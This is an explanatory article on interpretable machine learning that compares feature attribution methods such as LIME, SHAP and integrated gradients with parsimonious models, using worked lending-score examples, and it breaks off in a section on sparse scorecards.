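# Feature attribution and model parsimony as criteria for understanding a model

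## Two ways a model can be understood

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns a description of a case into a prediction. A bank might use one to estimate, from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, whether the applicant will repay a loan. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit past cases. The resulting model can be accurate even if no one, including its builders, can explain its predictions. Researchers in the field that works on this problem, called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI, have two different ideas of what it means to understand a model. The first is feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The second is parsimony, which means keeping the model small enough for a person to grasp all of it.

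### Models and features

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, using parameters set by earlier measurements. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is a model with one parameter, and a neural network with a billion parameters differs from it mainly in size and form. Anyone who has the network's code can compute its output for any input, just as anyone can with Newton's law, but people don't understand the network's computation.

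A feature is an input variable of a model, such as income, age or the number of late payments. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, reserves the word for inputs that mean something by themselves, so a postal code counts and a pixel does not. Most writers call every input a feature. The narrower definition still reflects a real limit, because dividing a prediction among the inputs helps a reader little if the inputs mean nothing to them.

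Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use the word "feature" differently. A network passes its input through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of those activations, such as a direction, that both predicts and influences the expression of some concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) requires less. It counts any subspace of a network's internal representation as a feature, and only further evidence can show whether that feature means anything to a person. An input variable such as an applicant's income is in the data before training starts, whereas researchers have to search a language model for the direction that represents "refusal". The term "internal feature" distinguishes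 such directions from input variables.

### The two criteria

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who reaches 60:

score = 30 + income in thousands − 10 × late payments + 2 × years in current job

The average applicant earns 40,000, has one late payment, has spent five years in the job and scores 70. Another applicant earns 35,000, has three late payments and has spent six years in the job. This applicant scores 47, and the lender refuses the loan.

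Under the attribution criterion, a person understands the model when they can divide each of its predictions among its features. The refused applicant scores 23 points below the average. The lower income accounts for −5 of that, the late payments for −20 and the longer time in the job for +2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction. In many methods the numbers add up to the gap between the prediction and some reference, so they depend on which reference is used. If the reference is an applicant with no late payments, the same three late payments account for −30 instead of −20. Methods such as SHAP and LIME produce such lists for models whose feature contributions can't be read off a formula.

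Under the parsimony criterion, a person understands the model when they can hold the whole of it in mind. The lender's formula easily meets this criterion because it has only three weights and a constant, and someone who has read it can work out any applicant's score. Its size is easy to measure, but for other models, different measures of size can conflict. Leblanc calls a predictor sparse when it has few non-zero parameters and parsimonious when it retains few features, so a neural network with thousands of weights that uses only income and age would be parsimonious in his sense but not sparse. In the wider sense, parsimony covers any kind of smallness, including having few rules or few leaves in a decision tree. Gambhir and colleagues liken interpretability to a short description length, where description length is roughly the length of the shortest complete description of the model.

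In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) explains why a small model should be understandable by citing the psychological finding that people can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two. She adds that a sparse model lets people see how variables act jointly. A list of separate contributions does not show that by itself.

A model can meet one criterion without meeting the other. If the lender replaces the formula with the average of a thousand decision trees over two hundred features, software can still list the contributions for the refused applicant, but nobody can hold the trees in mind. General surveys tend not to separate the criteria. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) counts a model as interpretable if it highlights some link between inputs and outputs or if its mechanism is obvious from its structure,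 although these are very different conditions. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) treats simpler models and better explanation techniques as two routes to the same goal. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the criteria most sharply. They define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, and attribution as a narrow operation on one prediction. On those definitions, even a flawless attribution method would not make the thousand trees any more interpretable.

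### Explanations and their faithfulness

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as why a lender's model led it to refuse a particular applicant, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, including how late payments affect its predictions.

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The thousand trees are a black box because of their complexity. A credit company's secret three-line scoring formula is also a black box, at least to the applicant, because nobody outside the company can see it.

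When people want to understand a black box, they usually turn to post-hoc explanation, which means computing an explanation after training for a model that was not built to be understood. In Rudin's example, the bank trains its thousand trees, then fits a simpler model to their outputs and reports that people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, say this approach is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged and so does not affect its predictive accuracy, whereas constraining a model to be understandable from the start shrinks the space of possible models and can reduce accuracy.

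The explanation may be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes the model, and Murdoch and colleagues call much the same thing descriptive accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For example, a refusal letter that cites low income is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model gives income no weight. An applicant who trusts that letter may find a better-paid job and be refused again.

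An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model computes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions but would be wrong about what the original computes. She also argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it redundant. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every approximation to fail on some inputs, but they conclude only that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing.

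Rudin's argument seems strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true of a model without copying it, as "With an income of 48,000 this applicant would have reached 60" is of the lender's formula. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, makes a similar distinction. According to the chapter, statements about what would change a prediction reflect the model's raw outputs, while SHAP and LIME are a kind of model on top of the model, which makes them less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

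Small models need checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. The check is trivial for a three-weight formula, because the formula is both the model and its explanation.

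### Lipton's division

The most influential account of this distinction is a workshop paper, Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton criticized papers for repeatedly calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and he divided interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?", while post-hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?" He then divided transparency into three levels: the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trained it.

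Simulatability is transparency of the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton noted that this can refer to the total size of the model or to the length of the computation for a single prediction. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions along every path has 1,024 leaves, but any one prediction takes only ten questions. With twenty questions per path, the tree has more than a million leaves, and one prediction still takes only a minute or two. A person can therefore follow a single prediction even when the tree is too large to work through in full. The difference is smaller for a rule list, which is a chain of "if this, then refuse; otherwise, if that, then lend", because a case that matches only the three-hundredth rule must first be checked against the 299 before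 it.

Lipton therefore concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable, not even linear models, rule systems or trees. A long rule list, a deep tree or a linear model with a very large number of features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eleven parameters, so a person with a calculator can run it in minutes, but no one could do the same with a linear model of ten thousand weights.

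Lipton granted that what counts as a "reasonable" amount of time is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, about the difference between a tree with ten leaves and one with ten thousand. Leblanc concludes that interpretability is an opinion, on which two competent judges may differ. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tries to separate the subjective part from the rest. Once someone has fixed the premises, whether a model satisfies the stated constraints is a formal matter that needs no user study, but a user study could refute the claim that a person can predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs. The number of leaves in a tree is an objective measure of parsimony, but whether anyone can hold that many in mind depends on people.

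Decomposability is transparency of a model's parts, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning by itself. A node in a medical decision tree, for example, might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs themselves must be meaningful, so a linear model built on heavily engineered features can fail this test. Lipton also warned against trusting the parts too readily, because the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk, for instance, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The eleven-parameter network passes the test of simulatability, but its hidden units may have no meaning that anyone can name.

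Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Neither attribution nor parsimony depends on algorithmic transparency, and the term's meaning has since changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three terms, but it defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the path from input to output, which is a property of the trained model.

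The meaning of "simulatability" has also changed. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it means how well an explanation helps a person or program predict a model's outputs. This is a score for explanations, whereas Lipton meant a property of models. A black-box model with a thousand trees could be impossible to work through by hand even if its explanations scored well in this newer sense.

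Parsimony therefore belongs under simulatability. Attribution mostly belongs on the post-hoc side. Lipton put LIME there, along with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels whose change would most affect an image classifier's output. He thought post-hoc explanation was worth having, because nobody can inspect the workings of a brain and so it is the only kind people offer for their own decisions. He also thought it could mislead, as when admissions officers cite "leadership" or "originality" for choices that disguise discrimination.

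*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires both simulatability and decomposability, so that a biologist can follow a prediction step by step and check it against known biology. It rejects attribution as a substitute because a list of contributions doesn't include the rules or computational steps behind the prediction.

Attribution corresponds only loosely to post-hoc explanation, however, and Lipton himself said that his division was not absolute. The refused applicant's −5, −20 and +2 came directly from the weights of a transparent model. According to *Methods Overview*, multiplying each feature value of a linear model by its weight, then subtracting the average of that product over the data, gives Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates for black boxes. The same arithmetic works for a linear model with three hundred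 features. Its parts are still readable and its predictions can still be divided exactly among the features, although no one can keep the whole model in mind. A decomposable model can therefore supply attributions without being parsimonious.

### Local and global explanation within each criterion

The distinction between attribution and parsimony does not exactly match the one between local and global explanation, although the usual examples make it seem to. Lipton remarks that a saliency map is only a local explanation, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, whereas a linear model describes a global relationship between inputs and outputs.

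But an analyst can combine attributions over a whole dataset. Suppose half the lender's applicants have no late payments and half have two. Measured against the average of one late payment, this feature contributes +10 to half the applicants' scores and −10 to the rest. These contributions average to zero, so analysts commonly average their absolute values instead, which gives 10. That number is a global explanation because it describes the model's behaviour across all applicants. It still falls far short of an understanding of the whole model, since nobody could compute a single applicant's score from it.

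A decision tree provides local explanations without further analysis. The path from the first question to a leaf, such as "more than two late payments, income under 40,000, therefore refuse", lists the conditions that led to one decision. This explanation is local but is not an attribution, because it assigns no shares of credit. In a small tree, the reader can take in the other paths too. In a tree with a million leaves, the reader can follow only the single path, though it is just as short and accurate. *Methods Overview* therefore considers whether each method makes the entire model interpretable, parts of it, or only its predictions. It would call only very sparse linear models and very short trees "entirely interpretable", if any models at all.

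Gambhir and colleagues describe the extreme case, a look-up table that stores an answer for every input in its data. Each prediction is completely explained by the value in its row, but the table has no meaningful global explanation because it contains no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

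## How feature attribution methods assign credit

The average of a thousand decision trees has no weights from which an analyst could read each feature's contribution, so the analyst needs another rule for dividing its predictions among the features. Three widely used rules are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. All three describe a prediction as a sum, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write as

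g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the starting value when every feature is absent, and φᵢ is the credit assigned to feature i. The methods differ in how they define absence and calculate φ.

A model with two features is enough to show the differences. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 10 points for a permanent job, 20 for savings and another 30 for having both. With a = 1 for a permanent job and b = 1 for savings, the model is

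f = 10a + 20b + 30ab

An applicant who has both a permanent job and savings scores 60, and an applicant who has neither scores 0. The last term is an interaction, because the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Savings add 50 points for someone with a permanent job and only 20 for anyone else.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), a method that explains one prediction at a time without access to the model's internals. It is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave almost like a linear model near a single case.

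LIME starts by describing the case in terms that a person can understand. For a text, the description is a list of the words that occur in it, even if the classifier itself uses numbers that are harder to read. For an image, it is a set of patches of similar pixels. LIME then creates thousands of variants of the case by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and runs the model on each one. It gives each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, it fits a small linear model to the weighted results and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation.

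Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The loss L adds up the squared differences between f and g over the variants, weighting each difference by the variant's closeness πₓ. The penalty Ω measures the complexity of g, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues limited explanations to K features by making Ω infinite for any explanation with more than K non-zero weights. Their program selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refits the weights of those features.

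LIME therefore depends on parsimony. Ribeiro and colleagues added the penalty because they did not expect anyone to understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of weights, even with every weight visible. Each explanation has to be small, however large the model is. A feature outside the top K therefore gets no credit, even if the model uses it.

For the applicant who scores 60, deleting features yields four variants, with outputs of 60, 20, 10 and 0. If each deletion halves a variant's weight, and the four variants occur equally often, the best fit gives 30 to the job and 40 to the savings, with a constant of about −13. The total is about 57, not 60, because no constant plus separate terms for the job and the savings can match all four outputs. With K = 1, only the savings remain, still at 40. If σ is so small that distant variants hardly count, the scores approach 40 for the job and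 50 for the savings, which are the points the applicant would lose if only that feature were deleted. The scores therefore depend on these settings, even for the same model and applicant. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb.

A rough attribution can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A list of a few words was enough to show that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

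Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole image. A model may be so nonlinear, even close to the case being explained, that no linear model fits it well. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits on the variants and showing the result to the user.

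### Shapley values

SHAP assigns credit using a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The task is to decide how much each employee should receive, given the profit for every possible group. In attribution, the features correspond to the employees and the prediction to the profit.

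Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change a feature makes to the output over all orders in which features can be added.

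Two features can be added in only two orders. For the applicant who scores 60, with absent features set to 0, adding the job first raises the output from 0 to 10, and adding the savings then raises it to 60, so the job gets a credit of 10 and the savings get 50. In the other order, the savings get 20 and the job gets 40. The average credit is 25 for the job and 35 for the savings.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output with all features present and the output with none. Symmetry requires two features to receive the same score if they make the same difference to every set of other features. The dummy axiom requires a feature that never makes any difference to receive a score of zero. Additivity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score under it is the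 sum of its scores under the other two.

The lender's model shows why these axioms allow only one attribution. Additivity allows the terms 10a, 20b and 30ab to be scored separately. Savings are a dummy in the first term, so the job gets all 10 points, and for the same reason savings get all 20 points in the second. In the third term, neither feature is worth anything without the other, so their shares are equal by symmetry and add up to 30 by efficiency, which gives each 15. The totals are again 25 for the job and 35 for savings. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the same argument proves the general theorem, because every value function is a weighted sum of terms of this kind.

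The axioms thus require the interaction of 30 to be split, and the resulting scores no longer show it. A different model, 25a + 35b, would produce the same scores for this applicant. Losing the job would subtract 25 points in that model but 40 in the lender's actual model. An applicant who has only the two scores cannot tell which figure is correct.

Researchers have proposed reporting more numbers. In *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) object that a single score mixes a feature's direct influence with non-linearity and interactions. They compute four numbers per feature from the model's derivatives: the strength of its effect, how much that effect varies between cases, how curved it is, and how much it depends on other features. For the lender's model, the derivative that measures interaction is 30 everywhere, so it would recover the missing number. The Shapley–Taylor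 index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends Shapley values to groups of features. If it covers pairs, it gives 10 to the job, 20 to the savings and 30 to the two together. These are the terms of the formula, but a model with 200 features would have 19,900 pairs to report.

Lundberg and Lee named their application of Shapley values SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They based it on a uniqueness theorem with three properties. Two correspond roughly to efficiency and to giving absent features no credit. The third, consistency, says that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set. They argued that these properties made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) refuted this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, using a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1. A method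 that always adds the features in the same order gives all the credit to the last one, yet it has all three properties, so the theorem needs symmetry as a separate assumption.

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, drops the complexity penalty and replaces closeness with the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose k) × k × (n − k) ]

for a variant in which k of the n features are present. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the linear model to match those two outputs exactly. In the lender's model, the fit has to pass through 0 and 60, and it misses the other two outputs by equal amounts, which again gives 25 and 35. Without the penalty, however, nothing keeps the explanation short. A model with two hundred features gets up to two hundred non-zero scores, and if an analyst shows only the ten largest, the scores on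 display usually no longer add up to the prediction.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models cannot run with features missing, so someone has to choose how to define v(S), the value of a feature subset S. This choice affects the scores as much as the formula does.

The simplest choice replaces each absent feature with its value in a fixed reference case, the baseline. In the lender's example, the baseline was an applicant with neither a job nor savings. Chen and colleagues use a linear model that takes height, weight and sex as inputs to show how arbitrary the choice of baseline can be. For the same man and the same model, a baseline of all zeros gives sex a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code women as 0.

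Instead of using a single baseline, an analyst can replace the absent features with values from many real cases and average the model's outputs. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values use replacements from the whole dataset, regardless of the present features' values, while conditional Shapley values use replacements only from cases that match those values. The two methods agree if the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

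Suppose that half of the lender's past applicants had both a permanent job and savings, and the other half had neither. The average score is 30, and an applicant who has both gets 60, which is 30 points above average. Under the marginal rule, when only the job is known, the expected score is the average of the scores with and without savings, which is 35. When only the savings are known, it is 40. The Shapley values are then 12.5 for the job and 17.5 for the savings. Under the conditional rule, knowing either feature is enough to know the other, so the expected score is 60 once either is known, and each feature gets 15.

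The marginal calculation ran the model on an applicant with a job and no savings, a combination that never occurs in the data. The model may behave strangely on such inputs. The conditional calculation is odd in a different way, because it can give credit to features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues cite a model of mortality that does not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi examined a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and found that the other seven all received some credit.

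Both results are consistent with Shapley's axioms, which apply to the value function v and not to the model. Body mass index is not a dummy in a conditional value function, because knowing it changes the expected prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem is no longer a strong argument for SHAP, because it determines a single set of scores for each value function but not which value function to use.

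Researchers disagree about which rule to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal rule for nearly all purposes, arguing that the conditional rule confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule for risk management because it does not test the model on impossible cases. Chen and colleagues accept both, for different purposes, and this seems right. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's formula contains the applicant's sex needs the marginal score, which is zero if it does not. If the auditor suspects that the model picks up sex through other features instead, they need the conditional score, because the marginal score would still be zero.

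Usage is just as divided. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but assumed independent features to make the calculation practical, which turns it into the marginal rule. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, whereas Sarpong and Commey list the marginal form as Kernel SHAP's default. The conditional form is much harder to estimate because the analyst has to know how the absent features are distributed given every possible set of present ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. A dataset may contain nobody else of exactly that height, so there is no one else to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every one of a person's values is unique in the data, the naive calculation gives all features the same credit, whatever the model does.

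### The cost of exact values

An exact calculation needs v for every subset of the features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and two hundred have about 10⁶⁰. Most programs therefore draw random orders of the features, or random subsets in the case of Kernel SHAP, and average the results. With random orders, halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples.

Tree ensembles are an exception. Their output is a sum or average over the trees, so by additivity a program can score each tree separately. Within a tree, only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it. A path with six questions involves at most six features, so the program can ignore the subsets of the other 194. The TreeSHAP algorithm uses this structure, and its running time grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. A thousand trees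 with 64 leaves each and a depth of six take on the order of two million steps.

This shortcut does not cover every value function. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that baseline and marginal values can be computed in polynomial time for tree ensembles, such as those trained with the popular program XGBoost. Conditional values are NP-hard, so no known algorithm can compute them in polynomial time in the worst case. TreeSHAP's "path-dependent" variant is fast because it approximates the conditional rule, using the proportions of training cases that went down each branch. TreeSHAP therefore offers two kinds of score, which differ whenever features are correlated.

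The same work proves that even baseline values are hard to compute for neural networks, including highly simplified ones. This is a worst-case result, so exact values may still be computable for particular networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an algorithm that computes exact values for general neural networks, and proposes using them to check the sampling methods. The computation attribution requires thus depends more on a model's structure than on its size.

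### Integrated gradients

Neural networks, unlike trees, have gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly, and a program can compute the gradients for all features in one backward pass through the network. Gradients used directly as scores can be misleading, because a feature can be responsible for the output and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, in a lending model where income above 50,000 makes no further difference, income would get no credit for the model's output on an applicant who earns 80,000.

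Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all features move together from their baseline values to their actual ones, and the method credits each feature with the change in output it causes along the way. In the lender's model, the gradient for job is 10 + 30b. Along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), b equals α, so the integral is 10 + 15 = 25. The integral for savings is 20 + 15 = 35.

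The scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at x′. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values. It can also be used to check the calculation, since programs approximate the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if they are built differently.

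The method needs a baseline input that represents the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision and a vector of zeros for text, and advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. Black pixels in the input do not differ from a black baseline, so they can never receive credit, even if the model recognises an object by its dark parts.

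Integrated gradients and Shapley values agreed on the lender's model, but they can differ on other models because they follow different paths from the baseline to the input. For each order of the features, a Shapley calculation switches them one at a time, moving along the edges of a square, or of a cube if there are three features. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients divide the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values are 170 and 46. The gap is wider for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it limits the output, while Shapley values give each feature half because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede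 that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

The original argument for integrated gradients was that the straight line is the only path that treats symmetric features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the method's uniqueness claims. The paper also gives four sets of axioms that each single out the method within a class of attribution methods. As with Shapley values, these results support the method only to the extent that one accepts the axioms.

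The method has helped to find errors. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the network's architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about bonds. However, Sundararajan and colleagues stated that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic that the network follows.

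### The choices behind a score

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices that users rarely see. Four of them changed the numbers above: the value function, the baseline, the path, and the distribution of the perturbed inputs that a method such as LIME feeds to the model. The table applies them to the applicant who scores 60.

| Method and choices | Job | Savings | What the scores measure |
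|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, each deletion halves the weight | 30 | 40 | Slopes of the linear model that best fits the outputs near this applicant |
| Shapley, baseline (0,0) | 25 | 35 | Average gain, over both orders, from replacing the baseline's value with the applicant's |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | 25 | 35 | Gain through each feature as both rise together from 0 to 1 |
| Shapley or integrated gradients, baseline (1,0) | 0 | 50 | Gain over an applicant who has a job but no savings |
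| Marginal Shapley | 12.5 | 17.5 | Average gain, over both orders, when random past applicants supply the absent values |
| Conditional Shapley | 15 | 15 | Average change in the expected score as someone learns the features in random order |

These rows are all correct answers to different questions, so the wording of the question matters. If this applicant lost the job, the score would fall by 40. No Shapley value in the table is 40, because the Shapley value averages that fall with the smaller gain that the job brings to someone without savings. Marginal Shapley values therefore do not measure how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, although that is a natural reading and Sarpong and Commey describe them that way. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the 40, and has to get it by running the model again.

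The fifth choice is the conservation rule, which concerns methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. These pass a network's output backwards, layer by layer, under a rule that keeps the total constant. They are fast, but the result can depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi show this by applying Deep SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, to the product of three features that all equal 1. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the scores are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, they are ½, ¼ and ¼. Ordinary Shapley values with a baseline of zero are ⅓ each in both cases, because the function is the same.

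Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices, and otherwise reflects those choices. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution, which includes the exact output under study, the baseline, the value function, the number of samples and the known weaknesses of the method. The checklist would help other researchers reproduce and interpret a score, but it would help the applicant less, because the applicant would need to understand the checklist to interpret the scores.

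### From single predictions to global importance

Analysts usually rank features for a whole model by averaging the absolute values of their SHAP scores over a dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that practitioners then tend to drop the features with small averages and concentrate on the rest. This may not be safe, because a small average does not by itself prove that the model can do without the feature.

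Averaging the absolute values of a feature's attributions to get its global importance removes the direction of its effect and hides how the effect is spread. Suppose one feature adds 2 points to the scores of half the applicants and takes 2 from the other half. Its global importance is 2. Suppose also that one applicant in a hundred has been bankrupt, and that bankruptcy lowers a score by 100 points. Measured from the average, those applicants lose 99 points and everyone else gains 1, so the global importance of bankruptcy is 1.98. The two features look almost equally important, although the first changes each score by only 2 points and the second decides the outcome for a few applicants.

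Averaging absolute scores over applicants hides interactions even more thoroughly than local scores do. Suppose all four combinations of job and savings are equally common among the lender's applicants. The marginal Shapley value of having a job is 16.25 for people with savings and 8.75 for people without. An analyst who plots the scores of many applicants would see two groups and might suspect an interaction, and Chen and colleagues recommend local scores partly for this use. The average absolute value is 12.5 for the job and 17.5 for the savings, the same as for the model 25a + 35b, which has no interaction.

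Instead of averaging, Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of varied cases and show the LIME explanation of each, which keeps the direction of the effects but leaves the reader to generalise. Another alternative, SAGE, uses the Shapley formula to divide the model's overall accuracy, as measured by its loss, among the features, rather than dividing a prediction. SAGE scores can differ greatly from average SHAP scores. A meaningless feature that the model relies on may change its predictions a great deal, and so have a high average SHAP score, while making them no more accurate.

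## How sparse and rule-based models are built

Attribution methods start from a finished model. Parsimony has to come in earlier, during training, when the training procedure weighs the model's errors against its size. Most methods for building small models minimise a sum:

error on the training data + λ × size of the model

The number λ sets how much a model's size adds to the sum being minimised. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) explain it for rule-based models in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule increases the sum by as much as misclassifying another 1% of the data, so a rule is worth adding only if it corrects more errors than that. If λ is zero, size is not penalised and the model can grow until it has memorised its training data. If λ is very large, the best model ignores every feature and always makes the same prediction.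 Methods differ in how they measure size and in whether they find the true minimum of the sum or only approximate it.

### Sparse formulas

The lasso, which LIME's program uses to select features, fits a linear model by minimizing its error plus a penalty on its size, measured as the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty can set some weights to exactly zero. Suppose one feature, considered alone, fits the data best with a weight of 3, and the error grows as ½(w − 3)² as the weight w moves away from 3. Adding a penalty of λ|w| lowers the best weight to 3 − λ until λ reaches 3, after which the best weight stays at 0. A penalty of ½λw² would instead make the best weight 3/(1 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

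The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, so LIME's program refits them afterwards. Statisticians use the sum of absolute weights as a stand-in for the number of non-zero weights because a computer can minimise the sum quickly, without getting stuck in a local minimum.

Scorecards count the non-zero weights directly. A scorecard is a linear model with small whole-number weights, such as the risk scores that doctors add up at the bedside. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe a method called SLIM (supersparse linear integer models), which minimises

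share of cases misclassified + λ₀ × number of non-zero weights + λ₁ × sum of absolute weights

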